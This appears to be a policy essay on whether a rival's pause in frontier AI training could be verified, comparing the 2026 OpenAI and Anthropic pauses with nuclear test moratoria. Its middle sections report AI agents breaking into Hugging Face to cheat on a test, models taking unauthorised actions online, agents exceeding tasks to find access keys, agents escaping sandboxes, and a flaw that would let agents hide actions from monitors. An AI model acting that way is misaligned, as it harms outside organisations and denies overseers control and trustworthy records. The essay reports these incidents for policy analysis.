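# Verifying a rival's pause on frontier AI training while its other capabilities advance

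## What a training pause promises and what it leaves free

A training pause is a promise to stop making more capable artificial intelligence models for some period. Company heads, researchers and legislators debated versions of the idea through much of 2026, mainly because they feared that models were gaining abilities faster than anyone could make them safe. Rivals might overtake a country that paused alone, so a pause would probably need at least two states, and each would want to know whether the other was keeping its word. Verification means gathering and assessing evidence of whether each side is doing so.

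Suppose a government announces that its laboratories have stopped training new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A rival continues to photograph the country by satellite. The largest data centres draw as much power as they did a month earlier, because millions of people and several ministries still use the existing models. The country keeps building new halls beside the old ones and receiving more chips. Over the following year it fields better air-defence radars, and its network defenders use existing models to help fix the vulnerabilities that the rival's intelligence service had been exploiting. The satellite photographs would look much the same whether the announcement was true or false. Even a rival that managed to satisfy itself that the announcement was true might end the year in a weaker position than it started.

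### Training, post-training and inference

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. A training run is the computation that creates or changes the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to make the prediction more accurate, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Post-training adjusts the weights further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions, and it does not change the weights.

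All three consume compute, the general word for computing power. Engineers count the total work of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. They often count a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that can perform roughly 10^15 such operations per second at its peak. Large runs get perhaps 40% of the peak. A run on 100,000 of these chips for 100 days therefore comes to

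100,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

For scale, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP.

A rule of thumb links this total to the model's size. If a model uses N weights for each text fragment, training on one fragment takes about 6N FLOP: 2N to predict the fragment and 4N to calculate the corrections. Inference involves only the prediction, so it takes about 2N per fragment. The hundred days of chip time in the example could train a new model or process three times as many fragments for users of an existing model of the same size. The FLOP total would be the same, which is one reason an outsider struggles to tell training from ordinary use.

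The mix of work inside the laboratories has also changed. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by GovAI research scholar Zilan Qian, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and was heading for 55% by late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%. These figures come from an outside firm and are partly projections. If they are even roughly right, a pause that covered only pre-training would have restricted two thirds of the two companies' compute in early 2024 and would restrict about 7% of it now.

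### What a pause could forbid

The narrowest pledge would forbid training runs above some size, say 10^26 FLOP. Runs that large are comparatively hard to hide because they need many chips for a long time. But the pledge would leave a laboratory free to keep improving the models it already has.

Forbidding all post-training as well would close that gap, but it would also block safety work. Engineers use post-training to teach models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and a good deal of safety research consists of training models in slightly different ways and comparing the results. A pledge could exempt such work, but inspectors would then have to judge a training run's purpose, which is much harder than measuring its size.

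A pause could separately target AI-led research on AI, in which models write the code, run the experiments and look for better ways to train their successors. The strongest form of this is called recursive self-improvement. A model can search for a better training method without any change to its own weights, so much of this work counts as inference, and a ban on training alone would not cover it. Developers could still use the findings after the pause ends.

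Few of the proposals circulating in late 2026 amount to a full stop. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline for American legislation on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the outline would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and would put independent evaluators inside the companies. It might also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to develop its successor. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress are less sure that slowing down is worthwhile. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, recommends that the government set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. It would then give companies that cross them incentives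 to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is much closer to a pause. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*, it would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and it would permanently ban superintelligence.

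Most of these schemes would leave many activities unrestricted. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and safety researchers could keep working, though a strict suspension would need to specify which experiments they may run. Data centres are disputed. Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a moratorium on new ones earlier in 2026, according to TechRadar, but Fist and colleagues list broad bans on data centres among the badly reasoned reactions they hope to prevent. The discussion does not cover missiles, aircraft or ships. Fist and colleagues also want to speed up defensive and commercial uses of AI and extend the American lead over China. If the United States adopted their programme, Beijing would see it slow one line of research while deliberately speeding up several things that Beijing has reason to worry about.

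### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether a pause is "verifiable" tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

- Compliance: is the other side keeping the pledge?
- Timing: if it broke the pledge, would the breach come to light early enough to do something about it?
- Balance: does the activity that the pledge permits shift the balance of power anyway?

Inspectors might have good grounds for confidence that a rival is observing the pause this month and still be unable to promise that they would notice a change of course before it was too late. Even perfect inspection would not settle whether the rival's other advances are a threat, since the pause permits better radars and a larger stock of chips. Whether the other side should fear these advances depends partly on whether they favour attack or defence, an old subject in the theory of arms control.

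Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should first get further ahead of China and could then be comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She disputes the argument that America leads at the frontier while China has other strengths, such as using AI across its economy, so that a slowdown would take away America's one advantage. Qian thinks much of this rests on bad information, such as the belief that China's plentiful electricity can make up for the advanced chips it lacks. But she also argues that how large a lead feels safe depends more on perceived threat than on benchmark scores. If so, a government could receive solid proof that its rival was complying and still not want to stay in the pause.

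### How good a check has to be

Nuclear negotiators accepted that no inspection system catches everything. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, gave the best-known statement of their standard in 1988, when the Senate was considering the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. He told senators that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, similarly aims for the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. It defines a significant quantity as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Either is roughly what a first bomb would take. For unirradiated material of this kind,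 "timely" means within about a month.

Governments have not agreed on such numbers for AI, but the arithmetic above shows how they might begin. If a party hid 5,000 H100-equivalents from its rival, the run that took 100,000 chips 100 days would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, so the breach would hardly matter during a two-year pause. With 50,000 hidden chips, the same run would take 200 days. These estimates are too optimistic, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and a cheater might need only to post-train a model it already had. Still, they show why the size of a breach and the time available to find it should be considered together.

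The interval between the start of a breakout, meaning a dash past the limit towards some decisive capability, and the moment when a response comes too late is the response window. The standard then amounts to an inequality:

time to detect + time to decide on a response < response window.

If inspectors have a 30% chance each month of exposing a hidden site, independently of earlier months, they will find it within six months about 88% of the time (1 − 0.7^6). If the window is two months, the figure drops to 51%, and searching for the full two months leaves governments no time to convince themselves and their allies that the evidence is sound. Inspectors who are good enough for a pause with a six-month window could therefore be useless for one with a two-month window.

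States have two broad ways of collecting the evidence. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which it uses without the other side's help. With them, a state can learn that a data centre exists, how large it is and roughly how much electricity it could draw, but satellite photographs do not show which programs its computers are running. In an on-site inspection, the verifying party or an international body visits places that the pledging party controls. Inspectors can examine machines and records and question staff. They may also learn secrets whose disclosure would make the host less safe, and a host that expects this will try to limit where they go.

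### Where governments stood in early December 2026

By early December 2026, no state had pledged to pause the training of frontier models, either alone or together with a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training for weeks at a time that year, but those were company decisions. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament had asked the British government to back a ban on superintelligence, and that the government did not think this was the right approach. In the United States, Sanders plans to revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January.

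During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House, which now calls the technology "super intelligence" or SI, promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council promised it "in November". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that neither side had made clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed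 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would help prepare for verification, since inspectors and hosts need a shared idea of what a test result means, but it would not commit either side to stop anything.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit there. Earlier that day, Trump had told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He sounded milder afterwards, telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). In the same article, however, Bessent argues that America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for its own laboratories to continue at the frontier, which is hard to reconcile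 with any pause in the near future.

Bessent also announced that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. This understanding covers the use of models but not their training. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

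China's opposition to an AI slowdown is easy to overstate. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) describes both presidents as rejecting a slowdown in September. Its evidence for Xi's position is a remark by a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who was asked about an essay in which Amodei called for both slower development and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Guo complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as translated in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to the framing and took no position on any particular mechanism for slowing down. Zhao's reading fits Guo's words better. Zhao adds that China's official but non-binding safety guidance already lists self-improvement,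 deceiving evaluators and escaping test environments as risks.

But the signals since then have been discouraging. On 16 November the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Soon afterwards, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". But he also said he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao does not speak for the government. The same article describes the status of the dialogue and the incident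 mechanism as unclear, and Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, apparently held no follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen.

Military contacts between the United States and China have meanwhile grown, and officials have become more open about the balance of power. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States was not trying to strangle China but insisted on "a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump expects Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) lists two pieces of unfinished business for that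 meeting, a set of import-duty cuts and the future of the tariff truce.

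## The training pauses OpenAI and Anthropic declared in 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026 and again in September, and Anthropic suspended some training work for several weeks around August. Both acted after their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Neither company had promised a rival anything, so they had little reason to cheat. Both also work in a country where reporters, courts and former employees can expose or penalise a company that lies. A pause should be easier to verify under these conditions than between two hostile governments.

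### OpenAI's August pause

In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) recounts that the company first halted inference on frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, and its staff then reviewed each affected job to decide which could resume.

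A second worry was Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra's cyber capabilities were "critical", the top level in its safety framework, and that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. According to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

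On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment" while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It was also still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Newspapers reported the announcement as a training pause. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so it had apparently ended before the announcement.

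The two-week pause did not cover pre-training or models that OpenAI meant only for research. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune (2026). Even for Astra, some training continued in environments that met the new security rules, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into those environments first. To check the pledge, a rival would have had to know which models OpenAI intended to deploy, and a company can change its plans for a model after training it.

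OpenAI wrote in a later post about preparing Astra for release that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Customers began to receive the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, less than a week after the restart. In August the company had called the large run "planned", but the later post describes it as "previously paused" and then restarted. The difference would matter to a verifier. Someone might have noticed the pause only if the run had already begun, because stopping it would have left many chips idle or free for other work.

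OpenAI also said that the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A pause is more believable when it costs the company more, but OpenAI gave no figure. Fortune published an estimate from outside experts of $4 million to $15 million, which covered only the compute that OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

### Anthropic's pause, disclosed afterwards

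Anthropic had reported three break-ins by its Claude models on 30 July. The models had gained access to real computer systems because an outside contractor's test environment, which Anthropic was using, had been connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's own tests, where testers had deliberately granted internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes both cases and discloses that some training had stopped.

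Anthropic's pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, reported that Anthropic had paused "training of unreleased models for several weeks". OODA Loop, a technology and security newsletter, summarized the pause more exactly as covering the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for pre-release models. An environment is a set of tasks together with the tools and scoring program that the model trains on. Engineers can remove the risky environments from a run and keep training the model on the others, so this pause may not have stopped any runs. Anthropic also suspended outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models and, briefly, its own internal tests. By the end of August, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, while some high-risk environments were awaiting manual review or better monitoring.

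Anthropic told reporters that it had wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and to harden its sandboxes, the sealed environments where it tests models. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave security work to pre-training researchers, and had product teams stop developing new features. Gizmodo dates the start of this effort to early April, when Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public, so it was not a response to the summer's incidents. The reassignments probably slowed Anthropic's progress too, although nobody called them a pause.

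Stronger security benefits a rival state by making it less likely that a model escapes or that criminals steal it. But it also makes a laboratory harder for foreign intelligence services to watch, and their reporting might be the rival's best evidence that a pause is real.

The press did not notice Anthropic's pause while it was happening, not even reporters who covered the company full-time and were writing about pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August, the day after OpenAI's announcement, that Anthropic still maintained that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require such a step. The article described both companies as taking precautions and concluded, "But neither is stopping." By Anthropic's later account, it had suspended some of its training environments for several weeks after the July incidents, so the suspension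 was probably under way when the article appeared.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second pause was wider. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training and tool use for its most capable models. According to Reuters reporting in The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, it had emerged shortly before the pause that OpenAI agents gathering data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks and had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

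OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, after 11 days, and resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of our frontier models", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This pause included internal inference, so it was broader than the August one and covered at least some staff use of the models. It did not cover customers' use of released models.

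OpenAI spent part of the pause attacking its own defences. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, engineers built training environments with no internet connection, then used the company's strongest models to look for ways out. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it restarted training. So the ban on internal inference apparently had an exception for defensive work that covered some of the most capable models.

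The exercise also found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many web servers use. An attacker could have used it to run code on other people's machines, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version. A government that found such a flaw during a training pause could keep it secret and use it, without having trained anything. This is a small example of the problem of balance, because work that everyone would describe as defensive produced knowledge that an attacker would want.

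OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone who relied on its announcements would have thought its frontier training was still paused.

### Better results from an unchanged model

Suppose OpenAI had stopped all training in September and left every weight as it was. Astra's results could still have improved.

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that sets puzzles for AI models, tested Astra early that month on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules the player has to discover. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it each new screen, stores the record of earlier moves and carries out the moves it chooses. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and a long game produces more than that, so the harness has to shorten or drop parts of the record. If it does this badly, the model may lose a clue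 that matters later in the game. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own method of managing context.

The 37-point difference shows that a score depends on both the model and its software, which engineers can still rewrite during a pause on training. Other frozen models may gain less. OpenAI may have trained Astra to work with this kind of context management, in which case the standard harness kept the model from fully using an ability it already had. A company that had given its model the best available tools before a pause would also have less to gain.

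More inference compute can help too. In December 2024 ARC Prize tested o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on an older set of puzzles. It scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times as much compute. That is a small gain for so much extra compute, and doing this for every customer question would cost more than anyone could afford.

However, a pause makes large increases in inference compute more feasible because it frees chips. If post-training takes more than half of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, as an estimate cited by Qian suggests, stopping it would free an enormous number of chips. Moving them to inference would multiply the companies' total inference compute only a few times. But a government could concentrate them on a few problems, such as searching a rival's networks for weaknesses, and might be able to increase the compute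 spent on those problems a hundredfold. A country that honored a pause could therefore be more dangerous in some respects during the first month than it was the month before.

### What an outsider could confirm

Nearly all the direct evidence that training stopped comes from the companies themselves. The press reports add little, because Nolan, Axios, Gizmodo and OODA Loop all drew on Anthropic's post or a statement from the company. Reporters found other sources for events around the pauses, such as the White House official who confirmed the delay to Astra, but that official was repeating what OpenAI had told the government.

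Outside investigators had better access, but they used it to study the Hugging Face break-in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined it with Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy models under control. Their reports cover what the agents did in July, so they cannot show whether a training run was paused in August.

On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August checks all the text that a monitored model produces and passes suspicious cases to automated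 investigators. Its records could help an inspector establish which models were active and when. But if agents can act without leaving a trace in the records, managers can presumably keep activity out of them too.

OpenAI's own knowledge was also incomplete. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. The incident involved misbehaving agents, not secret training, but a company that takes time to find out what its own computers have been doing can make an inaccurate declaration in good faith. A treaty would need a procedure for handling such errors.

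Employees may be the best witnesses to a pause, because a large training run occupies many people, who would notice if it stopped. The staff accounts that became public in the autumn concerned dismissals at OpenAI. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account. Neither man is quoted as saying that training continued during a pause. But if employees think that talking to evaluators can get them fired, their silence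 is weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

Courts might eventually produce more evidence. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which could include the dates of training runs. But the records would arrive months or years after the event, too late for a government to respond in time.

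The companies probably did what they said. They volunteered embarrassing facts about their models, the pauses delayed work they were eager to finish, and no dismissed employee is reported to have contradicted the dates. But this judgement depends on the companies' motives, and it would not apply to a government that stood to gain a military advantage from lying. The pauses were also too short for most kinds of checking. Inspectors with a 30% chance each month of exposing a hidden breach, as in the earlier example, would have had about a 12% chance of doing so within 11 days (1 − 0.7^(11/30)).

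### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have addressed the problem of trust mainly by inviting outsiders in. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same that day. Tom's Guide reported that the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. At the end of the month, several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

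Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive, so evaluators examine material the public cannot see and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but cannot veto its findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction.

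Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was the first evaluator Anthropic named. Accenture has been Anthropic's commercial partner since 2025, and Anthropic pays for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide noted that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

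OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall well short of what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports this criticism of the terms, stating that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

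The projects examine quite different things. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) contains its four questions, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on Apollo's access.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Main limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | CNA |
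| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish | CNA |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run to date | Access to that run's checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records | Mowshowitz |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview | Apollo Research, UA.News |
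| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December; no publication about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Transluce |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers | Mowshowitz |

The emphasis on behaviour is understandable, because Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed, and a second reviewer might catch such misalignment. But reviewing behaviour is a different task from checking that training has stopped.

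### Whether an embedded evaluator could certify a halt

To certify a halt, an evaluator would have to show that the halted training was not happening anywhere in the company. That would take a full list of the company's chips, including any it rents, records of the work they did, and some independent reason to think the records are complete. The published terms do not promise this to any of the evaluators.

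METR's team at Anthropic comes closest. People with broad access to internal systems would probably notice a large, openly organised training run. Secrecy about model architecture would hardly hinder them, since they would only need to know that a run was active, not how the model was built. They could be much less sure about a run that managers had hidden from most of the staff. Six people who see roughly what the risk assessment teams see could be misled in the same way.

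METR might be able to corroborate a past pause in one of OpenAI's runs. It can sample checkpoints, copies of the weights that engineers save at intervals during training. If the large run was under way in September and its checkpoints carry reliable dates, they should show a gap from 20 September to 1 October. Such a gap would be the first evidence for the pause that did not rest entirely on OpenAI's word. However, looking for one is not part of METR's agreement, and a gap in one run would not show how the company was using its other chips.

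The rules on publication would also hinder verification. A training pause mainly concerns unreleased models, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can include them only in the unredacted report that it gives to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a run had quietly restarted, Apollo could ask OpenAI for an attestation and, if the company refused, could publish the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. An alert reader might infer what had happened, but a government deciding whether to abandon its own pause would want stronger evidence.

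Both companies can choose their evaluators, and OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access. Inspectors from a rival state would presumably not accept such an arrangement, and the companies would be far more reluctant to let them in. The existing scheme could inform a domestic audience better if the evaluators were free to report quickly. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication of assessments, according to CNA. With those rights and employee-like access, a METR team at OpenAI could have told the public on 2 October that training had resumed, three weeks before the company did.

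## Nuclear test moratoria, 1958 to today

Nuclear states have also paused testing, for years at a time and with hostile intelligence services watching. Like a training run, a nuclear test is the step in which designers find out whether something new works, and a government can give it up while it keeps its warheads, builds more missiles and goes on paying its designers. The halts that began in 1958, 1985 and the early 1990s turned out very differently.

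### The halt of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. In August President Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. All three countries hurried through more tests in the weeks before that date, as Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, and then none of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

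Nobody inspected for compliance with the 1958 moratorium. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, although it would hold off voluntarily. The Soviet Union had said it would not test unless the Western powers did, and France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began on 1 September and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest in history, at roughly 50 megatons. State Department historians note that the American government knew of the announcement in advance through intelligence channels. The warning was apparently short, since officials were still drafting their reply that evening.

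A week later, in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July, under pressure from their military and during the Berlin crisis, and that contingency preparations at the test sites had been going on "for many months". The agencies were writing in hindsight, so their account doesn't show that anyone in Washington had treated the preparations as a warning. They were also still unsure whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly during the moratorium. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, had told Kennedy in April that detecting a small Soviet test would be a matter of luck.

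The Soviet preparations did not violate the moratorium, which covered only explosions. The Soviet Union was further along than the United States, where Kennedy had decided in late July 1961 to prepare for tests but not to hold any before 1962. The United States began underground tests within two weeks of the Soviet resumption but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring.

This breach was tolerable by Nitze's standard. Everyone knew of it at once, and there was time to respond because the CIA thought it very unlikely that development tests could produce usable new weapons within a few months. Kennedy drew a harsher lesson and said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer an uninspected moratorium. But he would have needed a rule against preparing to test, with inspectors at the test sites to check it, since inspectors looking for explosions would not have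 helped him. A training pause has the same gap if it lets a laboratory collect data, install chips and write the code for its next large run.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Underground nuclear tests are harder to identify than atmospheric ones, which spread radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. An underground test may produce only a tremor, and many thousands of natural tremors occur each year.

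Explosions and earthquakes produce different tremors because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. The push mainly produces compression waves, called P waves, which travel fastest. The sliding produces stronger shear waves, called S waves, and stronger surface waves. Seismologists therefore compare the strength of the P waves with that of the others. They also calculate the event's location and depth. An event 30 kilometres down must be an earthquake, because nobody can dig that deep.

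Small tests were the hard case. Their surface waves fade into the background before they reach a distant station, and there are far more small earthquakes than large ones. For explosions in the hard rock of the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, seismologists use roughly

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A one-kiloton test produces a seismic magnitude of 4.45, and a test a tenth as large produces 3.7. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so catching the smaller tests means sorting through five or six times as many earthquakes (10^0.75 ≈ 5.6).

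In the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet scientists agreed in Geneva that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Within months the Americans stopped trusting this figure, because an Air Force office had studied new test data and concluded that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than the experts had assumed. Soviet delegates rightly rejected the claim. According to Burr and Montford, the estimate was too high "by a significant factor", but the work was so secret that the mistake took years to find. Meanwhile, George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 events a year to have a real chance of identifying small tests.

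Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation raised a second worry, that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would push on the walls more gently and produce a much weaker tremor. Kistiakowsky said that in theory a 100-kiloton explosion could look like a half-kiloton one. A scientific panel estimated that muffling ten kilotons this way would take a cavity of a million cubic metres, the volume of a sphere about 125 metres across. But critics of a ban only had to show that such cheating was possible, and nobody could yet rule it out.

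### Three inspections or seven

American negotiators concluded that instruments had to be backed by on-site inspections. One participant recalled that Washington would accept no plan without inspections, in an account published by ADST (2016), an association that records diplomats' memories. If a seismograph showed something suspicious, a team would visit the site to look for signs of a test.

The two sides then argued over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States first asked for 20. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in late 1961 and revived it a year later. In February 1963 the United States lowered its request to seven, according to a chronology in Time, and Burr and Montford found that Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

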